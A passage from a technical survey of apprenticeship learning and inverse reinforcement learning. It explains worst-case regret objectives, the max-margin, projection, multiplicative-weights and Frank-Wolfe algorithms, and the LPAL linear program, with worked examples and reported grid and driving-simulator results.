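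The guaranteed margin over the expert, v*, is positive only if some policy collects strictly more of every feature than the expert does. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a policy could beat the bad expert on all three features, so v* was positive. The fast expert already drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could improve on those two features and v* was zero. The learner still had fewer collisions than the fast expert, but the objective did not require this, since a copy of the expert would have solved the minimax problem equally well. The worst case depends only on the feature where the learner gains least, so when it can gain nothing on one feature, improvements on the others do not raise v*.

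By the same reasoning, uncertainty about a single sign can remove the guarantee of improving on the expert. Suppose the analyst is sure of every sign but one, and includes that feature in both its original and negated forms. No policy can collect both more and less of it than the expert, so v* drops to zero. The learner may still drive more safely than the expert, but the objective does not guarantee it.

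### Why the order of moves does not matter

In the objective, the learner commits to a policy and the adversary replies with the worst reward for it. This order seems to favour the adversary. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the adversary does just as well if it commits first and the learner replies:

min over π of max over w of w·(μ_E − μ) = max over w of min over π of w·(μ_E − μ).

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky et al., 2019) uses the swap for any convex set of weights. The easy half of the theorem is that the right side cannot exceed the left, because each player does at least as well moving second as moving first. For the L1-ball, the other half has a short geometric proof.

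Let c be the largest regret that the adversary can guarantee by moving first. The vectors within c of μ_E in every coordinate form a box. If some policy's feature expectations lie in the box, the learner can commit to that policy and, by the dual-norm formula, its regret never exceeds c. If no policy's feature expectations lie in the box, a flat boundary separates the box from the set of achievable feature expectations, because both are convex. Let w be the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the box and scaled so that ‖w‖₁ = 1. The smallest value of w·x in the box is w·μ_E − c. Every achievable μ lies on the other side of the boundary, so w·μ < w·μ_E − c, and the learner's regret under w exceeds c whichever policy it picks. The adversary could therefore guarantee more than c by committing to w, which contradicts the definition of c.

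The proof relies on mixing, which makes the achievable set convex. Without mixing, the learner in the example would have to use A, B or C alone. If it moved first, its best choice over the L1-ball would be C, with a worst-case regret of 1. If the adversary moved first, the worst case would be 0, because the expert is half A and half B, and one of the two must do at least as well as their average. With mixing, the learner can also reach the point (2, 2), and the worst case is 0 in either order.

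Syed and Schapire use the swap to give another proof that v* ≥ 0. Once the adversary has fixed a reward, the learner can reply with an optimal deterministic policy, which is at least as good as the expert's. This proof therefore doesn't require the expert's policy to be available to the learner.

The swapped problem is to find the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. Belogolovsky and colleagues call the search for the policy apprenticeship learning and the search for the weights inverse reinforcement learning. The two searches have the same value, but the weights do not directly give the learner a safe policy. In the example, (−½, −½) is an optimal choice for the adversary over the L1-ball, and A is a best reply to it, yet a learner that chooses A can lose 2. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from the swapped problem and adds a bonus for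 randomness in the learner's actions, which leaves only one best policy for each reward. Older algorithms average over many replies instead.

### Regret relative to the best policy

The comparison with the expert is a choice. The learner could instead measure its loss against the policy that is best for each reward:

min over π of max over w of [max over π′ of w·μ′ − w·μ].

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, define this loss as the gap in performance between the best strategy chosen after the reward is revealed and the strategy chosen before. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same criterion to users who cannot state their reward precisely. They aim to ask users for only as much precision as is needed to find a near-optimal policy.

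For any one reward, the two kinds of regret differ by the expert's own shortfall:

optimum − learner = (optimum − expert) + (expert − learner).

If the expert is within δ of optimal under the true reward, and the learner's worst-case regret relative to the expert is ε, then the learner is within δ + ε of optimal. If W contains only rewards for which the expert is optimal, the first bracket is always zero and the two criteria coincide.

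Otherwise the two objectives can lead to very different policies. Keep A, B and C, but let the expert always follow A, so that μ_E = (4, 0). A learner that minimises worst-case regret relative to the expert copies A, even over the simplex, because no other policy collects as much of the first feature. If only the second feature matters, A returns 0, while B would return 4. A learner that minimises worst-case regret relative to the best policy does not use the demonstrations. Over the simplex it picks C, and its regret is at most 1. Over the L1-ball it mixes A and B equally, and its regret is at most 2.

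Randomising can help here too, if the learner uses the right proportions. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with a single decision between three actions and two possible rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), where Δ is small. The first action never loses more than Δ. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and the second otherwise, and loses at most Δ/(1 + Δ). Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the first two actions equally is also better than taking the first alone, but that mixture loses ½ under the first reward. For Δ = 0.1, the worst-case losses are 0.1 for the first action, about 0.09 for the best mixture and 0.5 for the equal mixture.

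Regret relative to the best policy is also harder to compute, because the best policy changes with the reward. Xu and Mannor prove that finding the minimax strategy is NP-hard in general. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study deterministic policies for a finite list of candidate environments, which may differ in both rewards and transitions. They show that minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard even when the learner prepares a single policy. Their proof converts a logical formula into a list of environments for which a zero-regret policy exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

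Neither result applies to the L1-ball with known transitions and randomised policies, because the learner then has to check only the ball's corners. It can find the best return at each corner by solving an ordinary decision problem, and then choose its policy with a linear program. Doko and colleagues' method does this when it has no demonstrations, since every policy then counts as a possible expert.

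### Worst-case return

A learner with no benchmark can maximise its return under the worst-case reward: max over π of min over w of w·μ. Syed and Schapire derive this criterion from their own by setting μ_E to zero, and recommend it when no expert is available. In their driving simulator, the resulting policy drove at medium speed, the fastest speed that didn't risk hitting anything or leaving the road.

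Lutz and colleagues describe regret as a less conservative criterion than worst-case return. Suppose a learner has two policies, with feature expectations (2, 2) and (10, 1), and the weights lie in the simplex. The first policy guarantees a return of 2 and the second only 1, so a learner that maximises worst-case return picks the first. If only the first feature matters, that learner gets 8 less than it would have with the second policy. A learner that minimises worst-case regret relative to the best policy would pick the second with probability 8/9 and never lose more than 8/9 on average. The worst-case return can depend entirely on a reward under which every policy does badly, even if the policies differ little under that reward.

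Worst-case return also depends on where the analyst sets each feature's zero point. In Syed and Schapire's simulator, a car that avoids collisions and stays on the road collects at least ½ per step of every feature, even at the lowest speed. If the analyst subtracts ½ from the speed feature, its values become 0, ¼ and ½, and driving at medium speed without accidents guarantees only ¼ per step. A car that stays on the road at top speed then guarantees more than ¼, as long as it spends less than half its discounted time in contact with other cars. The subtraction doesn't change either kind of regret, because a constant added to the reward cancels out.

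Maximizing worst-case return is of little use with the L1-ball. The worst-case return of a policy is −‖μ‖∞, so the learner minimizes its largest feature expectation in absolute value, regardless of whether that feature is good or bad. If some policy can stay where all features are zero, that policy is optimal.

Brown and colleagues compared a policy built for robust returns with one built for robust regret relative to a demonstrator, on a grid where the demonstrator had visited white cells but never red ones. They sampled rewards by plausibility and considered the worst 5% of outcomes rather than the single worst. Optimizing for robust returns meant allowing for rewards that penalize white cells and penalize red cells only slightly more, and the resulting policy's returns varied less across rewards. The policy built for robust regret followed the demonstrator's performance more closely. *Policy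 Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a 2021 extension of that work, explains that measuring regret against the demonstrator makes it riskier to explore states the demonstrator did not visit.

That is a good property when the expert is competent and the learner mainly needs to do no worse, as with a car that takes over from a careful driver. It is a poor one when the expert is bad and nobody knows the signs of the features, because the learner then reproduces the expert's faults. Regret relative to the best policy makes more sense when there is no expert, when the learner can ask its users further questions about the reward, or when it must act in a new environment where nobody has seen the expert perform. Worst-case return is appropriate when the learner must not fall below a set level, such as a minimum income or fuel reserve. The analyst then needs to know the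 sign of each feature and justify where its zero lies.

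## Algorithms that alternate between guessing a reward and planning

There are far too many deterministic policies to list, but finding the best one for a single known reward is a standard planning problem. Methods such as value iteration solve it in time that depends on the number of states and actions, not on the number of policies. The first algorithms for the worst-case problem therefore work in rounds. In each round, they choose a reward on which the learner still does badly, plan for it, and add the new policy to those already found.

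### The max-margin method

Abbeel and Ng's first method starts from an arbitrary policy with feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾ and repeats four steps:

1. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the largest margin t. That is, maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ⁽ʲ⁾ + t for each earlier policy j.
2. Stop if t ≤ ε.
3. Compute an optimal policy for the reward Φw.
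4. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add them to the list, and return to step 1.

Step 1 solves the same problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. Here one set contains only μ_E and the other contains the feature expectations of the policies found so far. The margin t equals the Euclidean distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of those feature expectations, and w points from that mixture towards μ_E.

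When the method stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert for every w in the L2-ball. The learner does not know w, so it cannot tell which policy that is. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose. A designer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, looking at no more than k + 1 of them, because any mixture in k dimensions has an equivalent with at most k + 1 components. Alternatively, the learner can solve a second quadratic program to find the mixture nearest to μ_E and use that. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches this approach, though its version requires a match from every starting state, not just on average over them.

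### The projection method

The projection method needs no quadratic program. It keeps a running average μ̄ of the feature expectations so far, sets w = μ_E − μ̄, plans for that reward, and moves the average towards the new policy's μ:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), where α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖².

This choice of α takes the average to the point nearest μ_E on the line from μ̄ to μ.

The three policies A, B and C again have feature expectations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), and the expert has μ_E = (2, 2.5). If both methods start from A, the first weights are proportional to (−2, 2.5). Under these weights A scores −8, B scores 10 and C scores 1.5, so the planner returns B. The nearest mixture of A and B is (1.75, 2.25), which reduces the distance to the expert from 3.20 to 0.35. The next weights are proportional to (1, 1), and the planner returns C.

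At this point, the max-margin method considers every mixture of A, B and C, finds that 31.25% A, 43.75% B and 25% C matches the expert exactly, and stops. The projection method can only move from its running average towards C. The closest it gets to the expert is (2.04, 2.43), which is still 0.09 away, so it has to plan again. The planner then returns B, which it had already found.

### Drawing one policy and keeping to it

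Both methods can end with a mixed policy, which picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor, and the two component policies are "always walk left" and "always walk right". Under a mixed policy, the agent tosses a coin once and walks to one end. If it instead tossed a coin at every step, it would tend to stay near the middle for a long time, and its feature expectations would be very different from the average of the two policies' feature expectations.

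The mixture has an equivalent policy that depends only on the current state. Syed, Bowling and Schapire showed in 2008 that the learner can obtain it by choosing actions in each state in proportion to the mixture's occupancy frequencies there. In the corridor, the learner tosses the coin in the middle and then keeps going in the chosen direction, because only the left-walker ever visits the left half.

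The mixture of policies matches the expert on average over runs, but may fail badly to do so in any single run. For example, a mixture can reproduce a careful driver's average speed by combining a policy that drives much too slowly with one that drives much too fast. This matters far more for a real car than for a simulated character.

### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire adapted an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had devised for very large zero-sum games. They call the result MWAL, for Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning. It works on the simplex, with features between −1 and 1, and the number of rounds T is fixed in advance. Every feature starts with a weight W_i = 1. In each round the algorithm divides the weights by their sum to get w, plans for the reward Φw, computes the new policy's feature expectations μ, and updates each weight:

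W_i ← W_i · β^(G_i), where G_i = [(1 − γ)(μ_i − μ̂_E,i) + 2] / 4 and β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

G_i rescales the learner's surplus over the expert on feature i to a number between 0 and 1. Because β is below 1, a larger surplus shrinks the feature's weight more, so the features on which the learner falls furthest behind the expert lose least. Dividing the weights by their sum then raises those features' share of the reward, and the next policy collects more of them. With 64 features and 17,000 rounds, β is about 0.978. A feature with the greatest possible shortfall keeps its whole weight, one on which the learner matches the expert loses 1.1%, and one with the greatest possible surplus loses 2.2%.

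At the end, the learner mixes all T policies with equal probability. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) explain why this works in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. In each round the learner plays the best policy for the weights w_t, so it beats the expert under w_t by at least v*, the guaranteed margin over the expert. The multiplicative update ensures that the learner's average margin under these changing weights exceeds its average margin under the worst fixed weight vector, chosen in hindsight, by at most a term of order √(ln k / T)/(1 − γ). So for every w in the simplex, the equal mixture beats the expert by at least v* minus this term, which shrinks as T grows.

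The average is safe because the updates are cautious. Each policy in the mixture is optimal for one artificial reward and may do very badly under another. At least one of these policies must do as well as the mixture under the true reward, but the learner cannot tell which.

### Thousands of rounds on paper, thirty in practice

The proofs for both algorithms bound the number of rounds. For the projection method, the argument is geometric. The new policy is optimal for w = μ_E − μ̄, so its feature expectations lie at least as far in the direction w as the expert's. Moving towards them must bring the average closer to μ_E, by a factor of at worst

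√k / √(k + ε²(1 − γ)²)

as long as the distance is still above ε. For k = 64 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the factor is 0.99992, a guaranteed gain of less than a hundredth of a percent per round. The distance can start as high as √k/(1 − γ), and getting it from there to ε takes about 56,000 rounds. The same bound covers the max-margin method, since its average is always at least as well placed.

The lemma behind this result has k in two places where the final inequality has √k. The final inequality is correct, because a vector of k numbers between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) has length at most √k/(1 − γ). As written, the lemma would give about 3.6 million rounds.

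MWAL's bound is T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²), where ε′ is ε/3 if planning and the features are exact. This gives about 17,000 rounds for the same k and ε. The two bounds are not quite comparable, because MWAL's ε also has to cover the error in estimating μ_E from demonstrations. When Abbeel and Ng allow for that error, they halve ε, which raises the projection bound to about 260,000. MWAL needs each feature twice to cover the whole L1-ball, but this raises its bound only to about 20,000, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features. With 6,400 features instead of 64, and no allowance for estimation error, the projection bound would be 8.6 million and MWAL's 35,000.

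Neither figure is close to the number of rounds used in practice. Abbeel and Ng ran both of their methods for about 30 rounds on the grid, where the projection method converged slightly faster, and used 30 rounds for every driving style they taught. The bound covers the worst case, in which each round makes the least progress the geometry allows and feature expectations are spread across a 64-dimensional cube. On the grid, exactly one feature is 1 at any time, so the feature expectations occupy a much smaller region. The distances that Abbeel and Ng plot, multiplied by 1 − γ, are below 0.04, so the grid met the target of 0.1 used to calculate the figure of 56,000 almost at once. The bounds help compare how algorithms scale, but they are almost useless for deciding when to stop, which the learner can do by checking t.

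### The grid and the highway

In the 2004 grid experiments, each of the 64 regions had a 90% chance of no reward and otherwise received a random positive one. The number of demonstrated trajectories ranged from one to 100,000. Abbeel and Ng's learner needed far fewer trajectories than the learner that mimicked the expert, and even fewer when it considered only the regions with a reward.

Abbeel and Ng also tried two baselines that used a single rule for each region. One always took the expert's most frequent action in that region, and the other drew actions at random with the expert's frequencies. When demonstrations were scarce, both did better than the mimic, because each observation applied to all 256 cells in a region. Neither reached the expert's level, since the right move depends on where in the region the agent is. The results somewhat overstate the main algorithm's performance, because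 Abbeel and Ng used the true reward to pick the best policy on its list, and a user who knew the true reward would not need demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a highway simulator, where a car travelling at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, could steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions above all) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on 15 features and chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. They report that the learner imitated every style qualitatively. In the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the teacher and 0.133 for the learner, but the learner spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the teacher's 47%. The guarantee of matching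 feature expectations applies to the mixture of policies, not to a single policy chosen by inspection.

In Syed and Schapire's 2007 driving simulator, MWAL drove more safely than the projection method, which copied both experts. With demonstrations from the fast expert, MWAL had 0.5 collisions per second, compared with the expert's 1.1. With demonstrations from the bad expert, it drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and had no collisions, the same reported results as with no expert at all. The demonstrations therefore mattered only when the expert did something well, such as driving fast, which makes the experiment a weak test of learning from demonstrations.

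### Away steps and a linear rate

The Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956, minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set. At each step it finds the point of the set furthest in the downhill direction at the current point, and moves part of the way towards it. Zahavy and colleagues noticed that the projection method is the Frank–Wolfe method applied to ½‖μ − μ_E‖² over the achievable feature expectations. The downhill direction at μ̄ is μ_E − μ̄, so the planning step finds the furthest point in that direction, and α sets how far to move towards it. They add that when μ_E comes from a sample and no policy can achieve it, the learner must cap α at 1, or the average may stop corresponding to any mixture of policies.

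The standard Frank–Wolfe guarantee removes a logarithmic factor from Abbeel and Ng's bound. The resulting bound is 4k/(ε(1 − γ))² rounds, or about 26,000 for k = 64 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1. It still grows with 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger. MWAL's bound grows in the same way, and Zahavy and colleagues point out that no method built on such hindsight guarantees can improve on this rate.

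Convergence is slow because the average includes policies that it shouldn't. Suppose μ_E lies on an edge of the achievable set, as it generally does if the expert is optimal. If a policy from an early round lies off this edge, later steps dilute its share of the mixture but never remove it. With away steps, the learner also checks in each round whether moving directly away from one of its earlier policies would reduce the distance faster. If so, it cuts that policy's share, to zero if necessary. The check requires no extra planning, only a record of the policies and their shares.

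With away steps, the error after n rounds shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ρn), with

ρ = (1 − γ)²C² / (8k).

This is a linear rate, meaning that each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of rounds. The constant C is the facial distance of the achievable set, which is the smallest distance between any face and the convex hull of the corners not on that face. In the triangle ABC it is 1.41, the distance from corner C to the line through A and B. If corner C moved towards that line, the facial distance would shrink to zero and the guarantee would vanish.

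The comparison therefore depends on C, and Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound it from the features of the decision process. For the same k and ε, and the worst possible start, the formula gives about 4,500 rounds if (1 − γ)C = 1, well below 26,000, but 450,000 if (1 − γ)C = 0.1. The linear rate helps most at high accuracy, because making ε ten times smaller raises the number of rounds by only about half, whatever C is.

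Plain Frank–Wolfe also converges linearly if μ_E lies in the interior of the achievable set. Zahavy and colleagues could not rely on this, because an estimate μ̂_E from a few trajectories may lie on the boundary or outside the set. Their theorem for away steps does not need an interior point, but it assumes exact planning and exact feature expectations for the learner. Both were approximate in their experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and a simple highway. Away steps still converged faster than the plain method, and the advantage grew as they used more computation to improve accuracy. Such precision is probably seldom needed, since matching μ̂_E to six digits helps little if the estimate is wrong in the second digit.

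### The cost of planning in every round

Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. This is manageable in a small decision process with known transitions, but difficult when the learner can only find good behaviour by trial and error in a simulator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that in the worst case the number of interactions grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the horizon H, the length of an episode. With four actions and 20 steps, that power is about 10¹². They consider it perverse to reduce imitation, a comparatively easy problem, to solving a hard one repeatedly.

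The remedy is to start episodes in states from the demonstrations, which show where a good policy goes, so that the learner only has to work out what to do from there. The interactions needed per round then grow as H³ times the square of the number of actions. But the learner gets less practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and the bound on its loss grows with H² instead of H. A compromise called FILTER starts only some episodes in the expert's states. It learned faster than the standard approach in four of five simulated control tasks. Starting half the episodes in expert states worked well for walking robots, and starting all of them there worked well for mazes, where exploration is hardest. The method requires a simulator that can start in any state, which rules out most physical robots.

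Another way to reduce computation is to avoid planning to completion for each reward. Over the L2-ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to μ_E − μ, so no search for a reward is necessary. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) continually recompute this gap and adjust the policy to reduce it, all within a single run of reinforcement learning. On ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration and no record of the expert's actions, the average normalised return was 16% above that of competing methods. However, the algorithm also learns its features during training, so there is no fixed reward set over which to state a guarantee.

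Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, replace planning with steps that need very little computation. They estimate a cost for each state-action pair, a value for each state, and the learner's occupancy frequencies. Each step samples a few pairs and transitions and adjusts all three estimates slightly. They also add a penalty, with strength α, for costs that depart from the analyst's prior guess. Without the penalty, the bound on the number of steps grows as N log N/ε², where N is the number of state-action pairs. With it, the bound grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of actions. On a grid the size of Abbeel and Ng's, with ε = 0.1, α = 1 and constants ignored, the bound is 70 million steps without the penalty and 7 × 10¹⁵ with it. The penalty helped to recover plausible costs in their experiments,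 but its bound is too large to be useful in practice on problems of any substantial size.

Two recent methods avoid the alternation by assuming more about the expert. In the maximum-entropy model, the expert acts at random but chooses better actions exponentially more often, so the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates these probabilities with an ordinary classifier, then solves one linear equation to convert the logarithm into a reward that meets a chosen convention, such as doing nothing being worth zero. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous actions. It trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into actions like the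 expert's, and derives from it how the value of an action changes as the action varies. It then uses this information to fit values once and a reward once. The method took 0.43 hours on a small maze, compared with 1.38 hours for the fastest competitor, and 1.87 hours on a simulated kitchen, compared with 3.33 hours.

The quality of the reward fell when Chen and colleagues cut the demonstrations to a half and a quarter, so the method suits problems with plenty of data. It outputs a reward, so the user still has to plan for that reward once, and the reported times apparently exclude this step. The larger difference from the worst-case approach is that both methods return a single reward, which is right only if the expert's randomness has the assumed form. According to *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), an earlier shortcut of this family, which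 learns values directly, implies an inaccurate reward because the values need not strictly satisfy Bellman's equation.

*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) keeps Abbeel and Ng's rounds but uses a quantum computer to speed up the computation in each one. The time per round grows with the square roots of the number of features and the number of actions, whereas in Ambainis and Lim's classical version it grows in proportion to both. However, the quantum version's time grows much faster with the required accuracy and the horizon. When ε and 1 − γ are both 0.1, those terms increase its time relative to the classical version by a factor of about 10²⁶, ignoring constants, which is too large for the speedup from any realistic number of actions to offset.

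For small problems with known transitions, a linear program is a simpler way to avoid repeated planning. Abbeel and Ng suggested one at the end of their 2004 paper. Its variables represent how often the learner visits each state-action pair, so constraints could apply to those visits directly.

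## LPAL: the whole problem as one linear program

A policy's return is nonlinear in its action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a state after ten steps is a sum of products of ten of them. But it is linear in the occupancy frequency u, since return = uᵀr. In 2008 Syed and colleagues used u as the unknown, which let them find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret by solving one linear program. They called the method LPAL, for Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning. It replaces repeated rounds of guessing a reward and planning for it, but requires a way to tell which vectors u some policy can produce.

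### Conservation of visits

In the earlier two-room example, with a start on the left and γ = 0.9, if the reward favors the right room, the ideal would be ten discounted visits to it and none to the left room. No policy can achieve this, because the first visit is always to the left room.

The Bellman flow constraints exclude such vectors. They require u ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

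where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′, and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the number of discounted visits to s. Each visit is either the start of a run or an arrival from the previous step, and arrivals carry a factor γ because they come one step after the departure. "Always go right" has u = 1 for going right from the left room and u = 9 for going right in the right room. The constraint for the right room then reads 9 = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 9), which is correct. The impossible vector would need 10 = 0 + 0.9 × 10.

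Every policy's occupancy frequency satisfies these constraints. LPAL relies on the converse, that every u satisfying them belongs to a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. To find this policy, choose actions in proportion to u:

π(a|s) = u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b).

Let x(s) be the denominator. Then u(s, a) = x(s)π(a|s), and the flow constraints become x = p₀ + γP_πᵀx, where P_π is the state transition matrix under π. The policy's discounted visits to each state satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution because I − γP_πᵀ is invertible for γ < 1, so x must equal those visits. Multiplying x(s) by π(a|s) then shows that u(s, a) is the policy's discounted visits to each state-action pair.

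If u gives a state no visits, the formula for π becomes 0/0 there. Any action will do in theory, since the policy never reaches that state. But the transition probabilities may be slightly wrong, and the agent could then reach a state where the solution doesn't specify an action.

With a known reward, planning is a linear program that maximises uᵀr subject to the flow constraints. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives the more familiar version, in which the unknowns are the state values and the dual variables are the occupancy frequencies. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the flow constraints confine u to a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because the polytope is convex, an average of occupancy frequencies is also an occupancy frequency.

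### The program and its L1-ball version

Over the simplex, the worst case is the feature on which the learner's surplus over the expert is smallest. LPAL adds one unknown, a margin m that may not exceed any of these surpluses:

maximise m

subject to m ≤ (Φᵀu)ᵢ − μ̂_E,ᵢ for each feature i, and the flow constraints on u.

At the optimum, u makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, and m equals that surplus. If the estimate of μ_E is exact, the optimal m is v*, the guaranteed margin over the expert. For a 256 by 256 grid with four actions and 64 features, the program has 262,145 unknowns, 65,536 flow equations and 64 feature inequalities.

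Errors in the estimates reduce the learner's guaranteed surplus over the expert by at most twice their size. Suppose each μ̂_E,ᵢ is within ε of the true value. A policy that attains v* then exceeds every estimate by at least v* − ε, so the optimal m is at least v* − ε. The learner's surplus over the expert's true feature expectations may be smaller than m by up to ε. Its return therefore exceeds the expert's by at least v* − 2ε for every reward in the set.

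The L1-ball treats a surplus like a shortfall, so each feature needs two inequalities:

minimise t

subject to −t ≤ μ̂_E,ᵢ − (Φᵀu)ᵢ ≤ t for each feature i, and the flow constraints on u.

Here t is the worst-case regret. Giving LPAL each feature and its negative produces the same program, with m = −t. This doubles the grid's feature inequalities from 64 to 128 but leaves the flow constraints, which make up most of the program, unchanged.

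The policies A, B and C from the earlier example, with feature expectations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), are few enough to solve by hand. Let them be three actions in a start state, each of which collects its features at once and ends the task. The flow constraints reduce to u_A + u_B + u_C = 1. With μ_E = (2, 2), the inequalities for the simplex are

m ≤ 4u_A + 3u_C − 2 and m ≤ 4u_B + 3u_C − 2.

Adding them gives 2m ≤ 4(u_A + u_B) + 6u_C − 4 = 2u_C. The margin m therefore cannot exceed u_C, which is at most 1, and the only solution with m = 1 is to take C every time.

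The L1-ball adds m ≤ 2 − 4u_A − 3u_C and m ≤ 2 − 4u_B − 3u_C. Adding the first of these to the first inequality above gives 2m ≤ 0, so the margin cannot be positive. If m = 0, both surpluses must be zero. Their sum is 2u_C, so the learner never takes C. Then 4u_A = 2 and 4u_B = 2, so the learner takes A and B with probability ½ each.

### From a mixture to a single policy

Unlike the iterative algorithms, LPAL returns one stationary policy. It also follows from the flow constraints that every mixture has a stationary equivalent. A mixture picks policy j, with occupancy frequency u_j, with probability λ_j. Each u_j satisfies the constraints, which are linear, so Σ λ_j u_j satisfies them too. The formula for π turns this sum into a stationary policy.

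Suppose an agent in the left room tosses a coin once to decide whether to always go left or always go right. "Always go left" gives ten discounted visits to the left room, and the agent goes left on each. Averaging over the two policies gives 5 discounted visits for going left from the left room, 0.5 for going right from it, and 4.5 for going right in the right room. The equivalent stationary policy leaves the left room with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, at each step and never returns. This probability is low because an agent still in the left room is usually one that drew "always go left".

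The conversion requires the occupancy frequencies of all the component policies, which the learner can calculate only if it knows the transition probabilities. Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025) note in *IL-SOAR* that a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can still follow the mixture itself.

### Solving times on grids

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against MWAL, Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm, on grids like those of Abbeel and Ng. The expert was optimal, and both methods received its exact feature expectations, so the test measured only computing time. The table gives each method's average time in seconds, over ten trials on an ordinary desktop computer, to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's return. MWAL appears twice because it can use either of two standard planning methods in each round.

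| Grid | Features | MWAL with value iteration | MWAL with policy iteration | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.4 | 35.3 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,320.7 | 1,402.1 | 11.1 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,873.9 | 1,469.6 | 588.6 |

LPAL was about three times as fast as MWAL with value iteration on the largest grid, and about 200 times as fast on the 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features. MWAL evaluates every new policy on every feature, so its running time on the 48 by 48 grid grew 38-fold when the number of features grew 36-fold, even though its theoretical number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In LPAL, each extra feature adds only one inequality. LPAL's time on that grid rose to 16.9 seconds at 256 features and then fell as more features were added. Syed and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra constraints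 made the linear program easier to solve.

LPAL takes longer to solve as the number of states grows, because each state adds a flow equation and an unknown for every action. Syed and colleagues say that the worst-case running time of typical solvers grows as the 3.5 power of the program's size, though solvers are usually much faster in practice. They also tried a linear program as the planner inside MWAL, which lets MWAL return a stationary policy. This version called the solver in every round and took more than eight hours on the largest grid.

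The 95% threshold slightly favors MWAL because it depends on the true reward. A real user does not know that reward and so could not stop MWAL when it reaches the threshold, while LPAL needs no such stopping rule.

### Tied solutions and worse driving

The results changed when Syed and colleagues used experts that were not optimal for the true reward. They returned to the driving simulator, whose features were speed, collisions and leaving the road, and built three experts, each as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The fast expert, for instance, had 1.1 collisions and 10 departures from the road per second.

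If the true reward depended only on the expert's best feature, MWAL and LPAL both matched the expert exactly. Syed and colleagues then drew 10,000 random weight vectors and averaged the returns:

| Expert | Expert's return | MWAL | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

LPAL beat every expert but did worse than MWAL each time. The returns are too high for weights that sum to 1. The largest possible feature expectations are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the others, so the average return could be at most 6.7 with such weights. Syed and colleagues presumably drew each weight independently between 0 and 1, which would allow an average of up to 10. Because returns are linear in the weights, averaging over so many draws is nearly equivalent to weighting all three features equally. The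 test therefore favours a learner that collects more of every feature, even where the worst case does not require it.

LPAL's objective does not reward a learner for avoiding the fast expert's collisions. No policy can drive faster than this expert, so v* is zero, and a copy of the expert solves the program as well as a policy that drives just as fast without collisions. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL did worse because it breaks such ties poorly. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the objective.

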